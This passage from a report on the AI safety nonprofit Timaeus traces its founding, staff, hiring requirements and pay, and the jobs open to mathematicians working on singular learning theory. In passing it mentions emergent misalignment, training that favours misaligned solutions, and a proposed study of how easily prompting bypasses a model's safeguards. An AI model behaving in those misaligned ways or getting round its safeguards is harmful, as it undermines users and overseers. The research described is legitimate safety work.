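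Murfet gave Filan two reasons for changing his mind. Years earlier, he had read Norbert Wiener's warnings about machines and thought the problem serious but not pressing, because AI didn't work. Once he believed that AI was going to work, the problem seemed pressing. The other reason was that he had seen his mathematics as a small contribution to a slow collective effort, one that might bring a result forward by decades. That motive is hard to keep up for someone who expects machines to do the same work in seconds for a few cents of electricity. Other mathematicians may find this persuasive as an argument for working on alignment in general. Murfet chose SLT in particular because he had an advantage in geometry.

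### What the students brought

In its launch announcement, Timaeus named five Melbourne doctoral students among its collaborators: Edmund Lau, Zhongtian Chen, Ben Gerraty, Rohan Hitchcock and Will Troiani, who was also enrolled at Sorbonne Paris Nord. Timaeus claimed a part in two research papers at its launch. Lau was first author on the paper about estimating the LLC, and Chen on the one about the toy model of superposition. Lau had started the doctorate in 2020, three years before Timaeus existed, according to the CV of Wei, who supervised Lau jointly with Murfet.

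The paper on in-context learning that followed in 2024 had a more mixed team. Its first two authors were Hoogland and George Wang of Timaeus, followed by Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and Liam Carroll, both former master's students of Murfet's, and then Wei and Murfet. A mathematics department can let a student spend four years on one hard problem, but it can seldom hire engineers to run experiments on language models. A nonprofit with philanthropic money can hire them much more easily, which is probably the main reason the work expanded beyond the university.

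Much of the group's older mathematics carried over into the students' later topics. Several of the students spoke at a six-week programme in Sydney in late 2025, according to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* page. Troiani translates Turing machines into linear logic, Murfet's earlier subject, because it has a kind of calculus that can be used to study how a program's behaviour would change if its code were infinitesimally different. Lau extended the minimum description length principle to singular models. The principle prefers the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data, and in singular models the learning coefficient controls how much of that description describes the parameters.

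Hitchcock's talk was about which neighbourhood of the trained network a sampler actually explores, which matters to anyone who uses the LLC in practice. Hitchcock studies how long a sampler takes to leave a given region, and has derived formulas for two special classes of loss function. Ji and colleagues have since found samplers straying too far in a billion-parameter model, so a more general result would be valuable.

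Gerraty wrote a master's thesis on conformal field theory, which physicists use to describe materials at the exact point of a phase change. Gerraty's doctorate applies quantum field theory and the renormalisation group, a method for relating a system's behaviour at different scales, to Bayesian learning in networks. This work would fit in a mathematical physics department, and a student with that training could have used what they already knew.

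Carroll's career illustrates the route in. He finished a master's degree in mathematics at Melbourne in 2021 with a thesis under Murfet called *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*. As he explains in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, for the thesis he varied the data distribution for small ReLU networks and found both first- and second-order phase transitions in the Bayesian learner's beliefs. (In physics, melting ice is a first-order transition, and a heated magnet losing its magnetism is a second-order one.) The Long-Term Future Fund then paid him to turn the thesis into a series of posts for AI safety researchers. He later co-authored papers with the Timaeus group while working as an independent researcher on money from Lightspeed Grants. He now has a research job at the Gradient Institute that Timaeus agreed to co-fund. Carroll didn't need a doctorate to get there, but he depended for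 a time on short grants, and his Gradient Institute profile also mentions work as a hiking guide in Tasmania.

### From a conference to an organisation

The founding took about five months, starting in June 2023 when a conference on SLT and alignment opened in Berkeley. The conference ran into July, and Gerraty gave talks there on mechanistic interpretability and on exact phase transitions in the toy model. Filan, who took a week off to attend the lectures, recalls first hearing of SLT from Hoogland as "this weird math theory". It seemed to Filan that within months everyone in the field was talking about it.

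In July the group published its agenda in a post, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Murfet had sketched the central idea of using the phases of Bayesian learning as a guide to how structure forms, much as biologists use the stages of an embryo. Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students developed the idea. Murfet later conceded that the proposal was quite speculative at the time.

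The next meetings were a retreat in Amsterdam in September, a hackathon in Melbourne in early October and a conference in Oxford in November. Timaeus was publicly announced between the hackathon and the conference. It described itself as remote-first, with collaboration mainly through online seminars and a Discord server, so it did not need to be based in Melbourne, even though much of its mathematics was done there.

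Sources describe Murfet's position during this period in three ways. One version of the October announcement lists him as Research Director at the head of the core team, while the other presents him as the outside mathematician who had set the agenda. *Embryology of AI*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, introduces both Hoogland and Murfet as founders. All three descriptions are defensible, since he led the research from the beginning while the university employed him.

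### After Murfet and Wei left

Wei moved to Monash University, also in Melbourne, in December 2024, shortly before Murfet left for Timaeus. The School of Mathematics and Statistics therefore lost both of Lau's joint supervisors within a few months.

This clearly benefited Timaeus, because its research director no longer had a university job as well. But it weakened the route by which people had reached the organisation. Carroll, Farrugia-Roberts and Lau had all met the subject as students of someone on the university's staff, and a nonprofit can employ graduates but cannot award master's degrees or doctorates. A new student at Melbourne hoping to follow them would have to find a different supervisor.

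It is unclear who would now supervise a doctoral student in SLT at Melbourne. Doctoral work on SLT continues there, and Gerraty was still a doctoral student in 2026, but names no supervisor. Thomas Quella, who co-authored the 2023 manifesto and helped supervise Carroll's thesis, would be a sensible person to ask, though that is a guess from his past work and he may not be taking SLT students. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute still listed Murfet under the University of Melbourne in November 2025, many months after he left. He may have kept an honorary affiliation, but the listing doesn't show that he is available as a supervisor.

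In 2023 Timaeus hoped to pilot a course called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety" at Melbourne in late 2024, modelled on the graduate courses in mathematical methods that physicists take. The founders recognised that drawing more scientists into the field might also speed up AI capabilities, but they argued that scientists would take an interest anyway, and that the open questions were when they would start and what they would work on. There is no sign that the course ever ran, which the departures may also help to explain. The nearest equivalent in Australia in 2024 was probably a new summer-school course on the theoretical foundations of deep learning. Wei created it for the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute and taught two of its four weeks.

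Other universities have since taken up the idea. Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto is teaching the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course that runs from 14 September to 9 December 2026. It has room for 60 students, some of them online, and no formal prerequisites. The second week covers the theory of deep learning, including phase transitions in training and how gradient descent compares with Bayesian learning. Students are graded on a research project that should contain something new. Lionel Levine teaches a course of the same name at Cornell. Neither is a course in SLT, but they give mathematicians outside Melbourne a way to find out whether the field suits them.

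### Jobs outside Timaeus

In 2026, a handful of universities and institutes employ mathematicians to study how structure forms in neural networks during training. Most of these jobs are temporary.

Wei is an associate professor in Monash's Department of Econometrics and Business Statistics, and lists SLT among her main research interests. She also belongs to the Melbourne Deep Learning Group, where Farrugia-Roberts wrote his master's thesis. Her 2025 CV lists three current doctoral students, all enrolled at the University of Melbourne. Of the two people who built the original group, only she still holds an academic post. She is the natural first person to contact about a doctorate on SLT in Melbourne, though she may not have a vacancy.

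Carroll has an ordinary job at the Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit that works on responsible AI. He uses SLT to build tools for AI safety assurance and helps to run courses. Unusually, a second nonprofit contributes to the cost of employing him. This lets a small organisation support a researcher in a country where it has no office, but it makes the job depend on two budgets. It is not clear whether the arrangement continued after the move into Resolution.

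The University of Amsterdam is the strongest European base. Simon Pepin Lehalleur was a postdoc there when Timaeus was announced, and the publications on Pepin Lehalleur's university page are in pure algebraic geometry, on subjects such as the motives of moduli spaces. It is unclear whether Pepin Lehalleur still works there, because the geometer Lenny Taelman's list of students and postdocs includes Pepin Lehalleur but does not separate current members from former ones.

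At the start of 2026, the same university advertised a new 18-month job on AcademicTransfer, *Postdoc position in Singular Learning Theory for Machine Learning Models*. It was in the group of Patrick Forré, who had replied to Skalse's criticism of SLT in 2023. The postdoc could work on the foundations, extend the theory to new kinds of learning, or apply it to language models. The salary was €3,546 to €5,538 a month, or roughly €49,500 to €77,300 a year with the holiday and year-end allowances. Teaching would take up at most a tenth of the time. The deadline was 28 February. A pure mathematician with a doctorate could have applied, since the university accepted mathematics on equal terms with machine learning. It asked for some programming experience and treated familiarity with the usual software libraries as a bonus.

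A comparable job in London was harder for a geometer to get. Lin's *Research Fellow* advertised a two-year post in Andrew Saxe's laboratory at University College London. The salary was £45,103 to £52,586, plus an allowance of up to £5,000, and applications closed on 26 March 2026. The project uses applied mathematics and statistical physics to study how a network's depth affects what it learns. Its applications include emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. Applicants needed a record of publishing as lead author on deep learning theory or AI safety, which rules out most people who have only proved theorems in another field. A partner group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden was to have its own research fellows.

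OpenAI funded the London job through the Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for the first round, so fewer than one in thirteen succeeded. Lau, a researcher at AISI by November 2025, helped lead the programme's call for research in learning theory. One grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing whether a training method designed to follow a known probability distribution can steer training towards complicated, aligned solutions and away from simple, misaligned ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also describe the danger that training may favour simple, misaligned solutions, which Silverstein and Ganguli approach from physics. If the method works on large models, it might also narrow the gap between the theorems about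 Bayesian learning and how developers train networks.

Grants like these create university jobs, but not on a predictable schedule. When AISI announced the awards, it expected to open another round in the summer. In *The Alignment Project*, it now tells applicants that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants should follow.

Jiayi Li, who took her doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, is a postdoctoral fellow at the Max Planck Institute in Germany, where she combines algebraic geometry with machine learning. She develops numerical methods for describing the landscapes of neural networks, and proposed a summer-school project on the LLC in *Symmetry, degeneracy and effective dimensions of neural networks*. Her position shows that a geometer can work on these questions with no formal tie to Timaeus or Melbourne.

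Many more jobs are available if the work need not involve algebraic geometry. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) calls for a science of training dynamics without relying on SLT. It argues that an explanation of one finished model applies only to that set of parameters, while an account of the training process applies to every model the process produces and lets developers intervene before training ends. Its evidence includes the abrupt formation of induction heads and experiments that vary the training conditions. Research groups of this kind usually want people who can run such experiments, so a mathematician would be competing with machine-learning graduates for work those graduates were trained to do.

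### Studentships

A doctoral student may receive a stipend and do some paid teaching, but the position is a studentship and ends with the degree. Gerraty is a typical case, researching singularities for the doctorate while working for the university as a Graduate Researcher Academic Associate. That job involves running tutorials, marking exams and setting assignments in subjects such as linear algebra and real analysis.

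Outside fellowships can pay for a doctorate where a department has no money for the topic. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, offers doctoral fellowships in AI safety, and its website profiles Zach Furman as a researcher at the University of Melbourne. Furman was an independent researcher when Timaeus listed its collaborators in 2023, and so joined the university at about the time its senior people were leaving. Furman, who once worked in aerospace, compares today's alignment training to judging by eye how much cargo an aeroplane can safely carry. The profile lists Furman's research interests as the LLC, Bayesian influence functions and the loss kernel, another interpretability tool, all of which Timaeus also studies.

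Mathematicians can still learn the theory in Japan from people close to its origin. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) acknowledges Joe Suzuki of the University of Osaka for teaching its author the basics of Bayesian theory and suggesting a topic between algebraic geometry and statistics. Such work requires a supervisor who knows the subject, but not large computers or a nonprofit.

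### Collaborations

Much of the activity around SLT does not provide salaried jobs. The most substantial recent example is the Sydney programme, which ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. Murfet and Wei organised it with the mathematician Geordie Williamson because many mathematicians wanted to contribute to AI safety but did not know where to begin. Besides the former Melbourne students, the speakers included Marcus Hutter, known for a mathematical theory of ideal intelligence, and Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. Through the programme, Murfet and Wei also worked together again after both had left the department where they met.

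Collaborations in this field often outlast the job or degree that started them, so a list of co-authors is a poor guide to who employs whom. Chris Elliott gave a talk in Sydney on the extension of SLT to reinforcement learning, which the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute credits to a team at Timaeus that included Lau, who was at AISI by then, and Farrugia-Roberts. In October 2025 Farrugia-Roberts was also a teaching assistant in Oxford for Barez's five-day intensive course, *AI Safety and Alignment*.

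Newcomers can join some of these activities without applying. The *Singular Learning Theory Seminar* meets weekly for paper presentations, introductory lectures and research updates, and anyone can join its mailing list. LOGML, a summer school in geometry and machine learning, offers supervised group projects. One project, *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment*, suggests tracking the LLC during a language model's safety training to see whether changes in it are related to how easily users can later bypass the model's safeguards through prompting. Such a project would give a geometer some experimental work to show employers.

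Mathematicians who would rather start by working alone on a theorem can find open problems in *Math for AI safety* (2026). One, named after the "opposing staircases" of the reinforcement learning experiments, is to determine whether the geometry that governs Bayesian learning also predicts which solutions gradient descent will select.

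## Staff backgrounds and headcount

Timaeus had four founders in October 2023 and about twenty people in April 2026, shortly before the merger. Papers, profiles and its own announcements identify sixteen people who worked there at some point. Only two, Murfet and Gietelink Oldenziel, have a documented background in mathematics. The degrees of ten others are unknown, so Timaeus probably employed more than two mathematicians, though never many.

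### From four founders to about twenty people

In the Effective Altruism Forum version of its launch announcement, Timaeus named a core team of four: Murfet (research director), Hoogland (executive director), van Wingerden (operations and finances), and Gietelink Oldenziel (strategy and outreach). It had also just hired its first two research assistants, Sai Niranjan and George Wang, whom it listed separately.

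Four months later, in February 2024, Timaeus reported a team of six: three core members, two research assistants and a research lead. Murfet was evidently not among them, because the same update places him at the University of Melbourne and describes his group there as a collaborator. The counts of four and six are therefore not directly comparable. If we exclude Murfet and include the assistants in both counts, Timaeus grew from five people to six.

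The assistants in February were Wang and Zach Furman, so Niranjan had presumably left or changed roles. Timaeus did not name the research lead. My best guess is Tom Burns, a neuroscientist with a doctorate, because he was at Timaeus early that year, but this is too uncertain to use in a count.

By February 2025 Timaeus had a team of eight and expected to grow to as many as twelve soon by recruiting research leads, scientists and engineers for full-time jobs starting that April. Murfet left the university at about the same time, and could have been either one of the eight or one of the expected additions.

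Timaeus's last published headcount before the merger, in its April 2026 hiring notice, was about twenty people across Berkeley, Melbourne, London and elsewhere. The team had more than doubled in fourteen months, but the later jobs were less secure. In January 2026 Timaeus was recruiting scientists and engineers as hourly contractors. Each job depended on a particular grant lasting six months to a year, and Timaeus could not promise to keep anyone on until it had more funding. In April it offered employment or a contract, depending on the candidate's preference and location. It never published a breakdown, so the twenty may include many contractors, some possibly part-time.

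Timaeus's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, shows a lower number. In July 2026, a month after the merger, it still listed fifteen team members, and Einar Urdshals was still publishing models there. But the page lists user accounts, which an operations manager doesn't need and a researcher may keep after leaving, so it doesn't show how many people were on the staff.

### Mathematicians on other payrolls

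At the launch, Timaeus had about two outside collaborators for every staff member. Timaeus listed thirteen collaborators on the Effective Altruism Forum, and van Wingerden and colleagues added a fourteenth, the independent researcher Rumi Salazar, in the version posted on LessWrong. These collaborators had most of the mathematical expertise. They included Wei, Pepin Lehalleur, the mathematical physicist Calin Lazaroiu and the five Melbourne doctoral students.

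The list was a source of recruits for Timaeus. Burns, Furman and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts were on it and later worked there. Carroll was on it too, but his co-funded job at the Gradient Institute does not count as a Timaeus post here.

Timaeus began by supporting a university group's research but, as its team grew, became able to do a whole project with its own staff. In a review of its first four months, it acknowledged that the papers on estimating the LLC and on the toy model of superposition had been mostly or entirely complete before it existed. None of its staff co-wrote the toy model paper, and only Wang worked on the LLC paper, joining that project late. By January 2026, all six authors on the spectroscopy paper by Gordon and colleagues were at Timaeus.

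Zach Furman's page on ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers, lists Philipp Alexander Kreer, Wilson Wu and Maxwell Adam as co-authors with Furman and Hoogland on the paper about Bayesian influence functions. The page doesn't list employers, and any of the three might have been an employee, a contractor or an outside collaborator.

### The founders

Hoogland and van Wingerden both have master's degrees in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam. Hoogland co-founded a health-technology startup, then trained in alignment research at MATS under Evan Hubinger and worked as a research assistant in David Krueger's laboratory. At Timaeus he led several research projects and helped with outreach and operations, according to his MATS profile. Van Wingerden, previously chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm, first ran operations and finances at Timaeus and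 was director of engineering by January 2026.

A theoretical physicist learns a good deal of mathematics, but neither founder came to Timaeus from a career in mathematical research.

Gietelink Oldenziel was a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics. His job at Timaeus was strategy and outreach. The announcement doesn't say which degree he already held or what his doctorate was about.

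Murfet is the only founder with a documented career in pure mathematics. In its founding post, Resolution presents his decision to give up tenure as part of its appeal to other theorists. But the university still employed him at the launch, so no algebraic geometer is known to have worked full-time for the organisation when it began, although its work is based on algebraic geometry.

### Who left before the merger

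The Foresight Institute speaker profile *Tom Burns* lists a doctorate from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, with a thesis called "Geometry and Topology in Memory and Navigation". Burns was one of the first to leave Timaeus, moving after a short time to Cornell University's SciAI Center in March 2024 to continue this research.

According to the University of Oxford's *Matthew Farrugia-Roberts* page, Farrugia-Roberts worked at Timaeus as a research associate and then began a doctorate in computer science in 2024. Timaeus still described Farrugia-Roberts as independent in February of that year, so the job probably lasted only months. Farrugia-Roberts kept working with Timaeus afterward and is the only author from outside the group on the 2026 reinforcement learning paper.

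Furman went to the University of Melbourne. The Future of Life Institute's profile, *Zachary Furman*, gives no dates, and Furman kept publishing with Hoogland, so it is hard to tell when the job at Timaeus ended.

All three known destinations are therefore universities. Three cases can't establish much of a pattern, but they suggest that a junior post at Timaeus could lead back into academic research, even as Murfet was moving the other way. What happened to Niranjan is unknown. Resolution names four people from Timaeus as founders: Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. Gietelink Oldenziel is not among them. He may have left earlier or not taken a founding role.

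### Classifying the staff

The table includes a person if Timaeus named them as a founder or research assistant, if a paper or professional profile lists them at Timaeus, or if Resolution names them as a founder who came from Timaeus. It does not separate employees from contractors, because an affiliation on a paper could mean either. Each person's field is that of their highest known degree, or the academic background Timaeus gave for them if no degree is known. Mathematical work done on the job does not affect the field listed.

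Urdshals is included because *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) lists Timaeus as the employer of every author except Lau. Garrett Baker was at Timaeus by January 2026, when the spectroscopy paper appeared. Baker's 2024 résumé lists textbooks and online courses under education, but no degree. Baker may not have had one, or may just have thought the reading more relevant, so the field is unknown.

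| Person | Source for the job | Highest known degree | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Murfet | Timaeus, 2023 | Doctorate | Mathematics |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Timaeus, 2023 | Not stated | Mathematics |
| Jesse Hoogland | Timaeus, 2023 | Master's | Physics |
| Stan van Wingerden | Timaeus, 2023 | Master's | Physics |
| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | University of Oxford | Master's | Computer science |
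| Tom Burns | Foresight Institute | Doctorate | Neuroscience |
| Sai Niranjan | Timaeus, 2023 | Not stated | Unknown |
| George Wang | Timaeus, 2023 | Not stated | Unknown |
| Zach Furman | Timaeus, 2024 | Not stated | Unknown |
| Einar Urdshals | Urdshals and colleagues, 2025 | Not stated | Unknown |
| Garrett Baker | Gordon and colleagues, 2026 | None listed | Unknown |
| Andrew Gordon | Gordon and colleagues, 2026 | Not stated | Unknown |
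| William Snell | Gordon and colleagues, 2026 | Not stated | Unknown |
| Chris Elliott | *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, 2026 | Not stated | Unknown |
| David Quarel | *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, 2026 | Not stated | Unknown |
| Marco Cozzi | Resolution, 2026 | Not stated | Unknown |

The totals are two people from mathematics, two from physics, one from computer science, one from neuroscience and ten unknown.

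### Was Timaeus an employer of mathematicians?

Of the six people in the table whose field is known, two came from mathematics and three from physics or computing. Murfet is the only one known to have done research in pure mathematics before joining. Two of six is a small share for an organisation whose central theory rests on the resolution of singularities. Even if all ten people whose field is unknown were mathematicians, the total would be twelve over more than two and a half years, fewer than many university mathematics departments employ at one time.

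A looser definition of "mathematician" would raise the count from two to four by including Burns, who applied geometry and topology to the study of memory, and Farrugia-Roberts, who specialised in statistical learning theory and the theory of computation while taking a computing degree. Including the theoretical physicists as well would raise it to six. The term would then mean anyone with a strongly mathematical education, which probably describes much of the staff.

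The table is also missing about nine of the twenty people at Timaeus in 2026, as it includes only eleven of them. Operations staff and recent contractors are harder to find than people who publish papers. Some theorists may be missing too. In the April notice, Timaeus mentioned a "theory team" and gave algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics, information theory, statistical physics, optimisation theory and learning theory as examples of its people's backgrounds. Murfet alone could account for the algebraic geometry, but is unlikely to account for the whole list.

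Degrees are an imperfect guide to who did the mathematics, since a mathematics degree was evidently not the only way into the more theoretical work. Baker's résumé lists books on probability, differential equations and convex optimisation, and includes Watanabe's textbook among those Baker was still reading. After more than a year as an independent researcher, Baker joined MATS in January 2024 with Murfet and Hoogland as mentors, and was later first author of the paper that introduced susceptibilities.

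The staff did prove theorems. For the reinforcement learning paper, they had to extend Watanabe's formula to data that a system gathers while its behaviour is changing, so the examples do not all come from one distribution. The proof follows Watanabe but uses Lyapunov's version of the central limit theorem, which does not require identical distributions, and adds a new condition. Elliott, Urdshals and Quarel contributed equally to the paper, which also includes the gridworld experiments, so the author list does not show who wrote the proof.

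Urdshals and colleagues also combined theory and experiment. They proved a theorem that extends the minimum description length principle to singular models, then compressed Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using methods that included storing each parameter less precisely. Models with a higher estimated LLC tended to tolerate less compression, and for that method the relationship was close to linear over much of training. Urdshals shared first authorship with Lau, who by then worked for the British government, so even in late 2025 Timaeus was still doing some of its most mathematical work with a theorist employed elsewhere.

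## Job requirements, selection and pay

Between August 2023 and April 2026, Timaeus and the research group it grew out of advertised jobs six times. Applicants never needed to know SLT in depth, but nearly all of them needed to program. The last round was the only one in which Timaeus described a job for someone who could prove theorems but might not be able to code. All six rounds allowed remote work. The table gives the other terms. PyTorch and JAX, which appear in it, are software libraries for building and training neural networks.

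| Round | Posts | Contract | Degree | Coding | Pay (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 1–4 research assistants | Contractor, about six months | None stated | Software and machine-learning skills preferred | $17.50 an hour |
| July 2024 | 2 research assistants | Contractor, six months | Bachelor's preferred | Strong Python, with PyTorch or JAX | From $35 an hour |
| January 2025 | 1 lead, 2 scientists, 1 engineer | Full-time | Lead: doctorate or equivalent; others: bachelor's | Scientists: PyTorch or JAX; engineer: machine-learning libraries; lead: none stated | $70,000–140,000 a year |
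| August 2025 | 1 engineer | Full-time | Bachelor's | Software engineering, machine-learning libraries | $70,000–140,000 a year |
| January 2026 | Scientists and engineers, number not stated | Hourly contractor | Scientists: graduate degree or equivalent; engineers: bachelor's or equivalent | Scientists: PyTorch or similar; engineers: machine-learning libraries | $50–100 an hour |
| April 2026 | 3 scientists, 1 engineer, possibly a lead | Employee or contractor | Scientists: graduate degree or equivalent; engineer: bachelor's or equivalent | PyTorch, except for theorists | $80,000–200,000 a year |

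### Seventy applicants for the first jobs

The first round, *Open Call for Research Assistants in Developmental Interpretability* (2023), opened about two months before Timaeus announced itself. The principal researchers, Murfet, Wei and Hoogland, wanted help with a six-month test of whether developmental interpretability was viable. Most of the projects were experimental, such as searches for phase transitions in vision models and small language models. Three were theoretical, including one on deep linear networks and one on the geometry of programs. The group was inclined to prefer skilled experimentalists who knew no SLT to weaker programmers who knew some, but it still encouraged talented theorists to apply.

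Seventy people responded, and the group decided to interview ten. Sai Niranjan, whom van Wingerden and colleagues named as the first hire, and George Wang became assistants, so about 3% of applicants got a job. If Zach Furman, who was an assistant by February 2024, came from the same round, the figure is about 4%. There are no published applicant numbers for the five later rounds, when the odds may have been quite different because the pay was better and Timaeus was better known.

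When the deadline passed, one of the organisers posted feedback, and the main advice was to make one's work easy to find and judge. (In later rounds Timaeus referred applicants to a comment about earlier hiring, probably this one.) More than half of the applicants could have helped themselves by tidying their pages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, or by making a personal website. Many came from data science, and the organiser warned that using machine learning is quite different from researching it. For them, the best preparation was a project in interpretability or something close to it. The group had also turned down some decent candidates because those candidates wanted part-time work, though the call had encouraged talented part-timers to apply.

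The advice about visible projects probably matters even more to mathematicians than to programmers, because someone skimming an application can't tell from a paper on derived categories, however good, whether its author can get a neural network to train.

Commenters disagreed about the pay. The group had $70,000 for assistants over half a year, enough for four people full-time at $17.50 an hour, or $35,000 a year. One commenter in Berkeley said they would have applied at about $50 an hour. Another put the lowest base salary for a machine-learning engineer at Google at $133,000, nearly four times what the assistants would earn. Hoogland replied that academia was the better comparison, that assistants would also get mentorship and training, and that the organisers were paying themselves even less. The group expected to hire mostly outside the United States, and a commenter in Chiang Mai, Thailand,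 agreed that the budget was good for that part of the world.

A doctoral student on about $40,000 a year was not persuaded. The student fairly objected that a doctorate ends in a credential that employers recognise everywhere, backed by the name of a university and a supervisor, and that the group could offer neither. An assistant could get authorship instead, and Wang quickly became second author of the 2024 paper on in-context learning.

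### How the pay rose

In February 2024 Timaeus admitted that it was paying well below the standard rates in AI safety research, and that it would eventually lose excellent researchers as a result. That July, it advertised for two more assistants and doubled the starting rate to $35 an hour, still without benefits. *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a Timaeus funding request from the same year, also mentions two additional assistants. The request raised only 12% of the money Timaeus wanted, so other grants probably paid for most of any hiring.

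At 2,000 hours a year, $35 an hour comes to $70,000, the bottom of the salary range Timaeus offered in January 2025. Someone at the low end would therefore have gained better benefits and a longer job, but not higher pay. Full-time staff got five weeks of paid holiday, unlimited sick leave, and a health plan in the United States or its cash equivalent elsewhere. The four posts in the round match Timaeus's expected growth from eight people to twelve, which suggests that Murfet was already one of the eight.

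Timaeus kept the same range when it advertised for one engineer in August 2025. In January 2026 it went back to hourly contracts, tied to particular grants, at a new rate of $50 to $100 an hour. Much of the apparent increase only replaced benefits. Timaeus started from a salary band of $80,000 to $160,000 and added about 30% because contractors had no health insurance or paid leave. At the bottom of the band, $80,000 plus 30% is $104,000, which is $50 an hour for someone working forty hours in every week of the year, or 2,080 hours. A contractor at that rate who took five weeks off, as an employee could, would work 1,880 hours and earn $94,000, which is $14,000 more than the salary, to cover health insurance, sick days and public holidays.

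Timaeus said that the top figure of $200,000 in April 2026 included a 25% bonus for people who worked at one of its hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne or London. Without the bonus, the top figure was $160,000, so the salary band had apparently not changed since January. As before, people who chose to be contractors got 30% extra.

Timaeus had been vague about relocation before it offered the bonus. When asked in January 2025 whether staff would have to move to Berkeley or London, where it then planned to open an office, Timaeus said it would probably strongly encourage a move, and that willingness to relocate could decide between two similar candidates. By April 2026 it could sponsor visas for London and, in some cases, for Berkeley.

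Pay has since risen much further, since *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* lists $141,000 for remote engineers at the lowest advertised grade at Resolution.

### What a mathematician had to know

Timaeus did not require knowledge of SLT in 2023, and could hardly have done so when so few people worked on the theory. The lack of an SLT requirement in later years is therefore not a sign that mathematics mattered less as Timaeus grew. From January 2025 onwards, applicants needed some familiarity with Timaeus's research, which they could get by reading its papers.

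Timaeus has raised its general mathematical requirements. When it hired assistants in 2024, it asked for no particular mathematics. In January 2025 it wanted scientists with a strong mathematical background, research experience and at least a bachelor's degree. A year later it wanted a graduate degree or the equivalent.

People with good general training could evidently learn SLT itself after arriving, or just before. MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* describes the fellowship projects that the two supervised while at Timaeus. Applicants didn't need to know the theory, but those who passed the first round were expected to do some background reading. Baker was still reading Watanabe's textbook the year before the susceptibilities paper came out.

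How much of the mathematics physicists and computer scientists could learn on the job probably depended on the work. Someone estimating a local learning coefficient (LLC) and interpreting the result needs to know what the LLC measures and how the sampler can go wrong. Extending Watanabe's formula to a new kind of learning is harder, because it requires following the proof and finding the step that fails. That takes years of practice at proving things, which an employer on short grants can't provide.

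Programming can also be learned on the job, but Timaeus was much less willing to wait for hires to learn it. Research assistants in 2024 needed engineering skills at the level of ARENA, a machine-learning engineering course for people entering AI safety. Scientists had to run experiments on language models, and the largest models they were expected to handle grew from billions of parameters in January 2025 to tens of billions a year later. The short contracts are a likely reason, because someone who spends four months learning PyTorch has used up most of a six-month grant.

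An earlier MATS fellowship description, *Developmental Interpretability*, calls the subject a natural fit for people from algebraic geometry, empirical process theory, dynamical systems and learning theory, but the fellowship gave priority to software developers who knew PyTorch and could get experiments running quickly on their own. In the later stream with Murfet and Hoogland, applicants interested in experiments needed engineering skills and some research experience, possibly in another field. Those interested in theory needed research experience in a field such as mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, and by default the mentors looked for publications as evidence of research ability.

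Until April 2026, the only post Timaeus had advertised without a coding requirement was that of research lead, in January 2025. It required a doctorate or equivalent research experience, a strong publication record in machine learning, mathematics or a related field, and experience of leading technical projects. These requirements excluded new graduates but not established mathematicians who had moved into machine learning.

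The theorist profile of April 2026 was therefore a change. Timaeus was looking mainly for "mathematical maturity", and required a graduate degree, preferably a doctorate, and the ability to connect formal results to predictions that could be tested by experiment. Programming experience was only a plus, especially experience with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The other mathematical profile, for a sampling specialist, was harder for pure mathematicians to meet. Timaeus wanted deep expertise in Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of random-sampling methods that includes SGLD, and comfort with running PyTorch experiments on large language models.

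Automation may have contributed to the change. In the same round Timaeus reported that AI assistants were already producing theoretical calculations, running experiments and writing code for its researchers, and that the hard part was now checking and directing that work well. Timaeus compared this to supervising graduate students, and favoured candidates who had done so, had managed research, or could show skill in working with AI assistants. Mathematicians spend much of their training looking for mistakes in plausible arguments, which is useful preparation. They still need to understand code, though, because someone who can't read a program would struggle to check it.

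### From application to offer

Timaeus had a short selection process for assistants in 2024. Applicants sent a résumé and a brief statement of interest and answered a few questions. Promising applicants had a thirty-minute interview about their background and another in which they solved a research-coding problem. Timaeus expected them to use language models during the coding interview, as they would at work. When asked which courses would count as equivalent to ARENA, Timaeus replied that it cared about the skills rather than the particular courses.

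For the full-time jobs of January 2025, Timaeus used a longer sequence:

1. The candidate submitted an application form.
2. The candidate completed one or two paid assessments of four hours each, designed to resemble the job.
3. Hoogland and van Wingerden held a thirty-minute screening call with the candidate.
4. Members of the team conducted a 45-minute technical interview.
5. Some candidates had one more interview with the team.
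6. Timaeus took up references, which it said could notably strengthen an application.

A candidate who completed the process spent four to eight hours on paid tests and an hour and a quarter in scheduled conversations, plus any extra interview. This balance is sensible for engineers, since a work sample is hard to fake. It is harder on people with unusual backgrounds, who had to do well on a simulated working day before they could explain their backgrounds to anyone.

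Timaeus trimmed the process in the next two rounds. The engineer's job in August 2025 had a single four-hour assessment. In January 2026 the screening call was with either Hoogland or van Wingerden, the technical interview took thirty minutes, and the call and interview could be combined.

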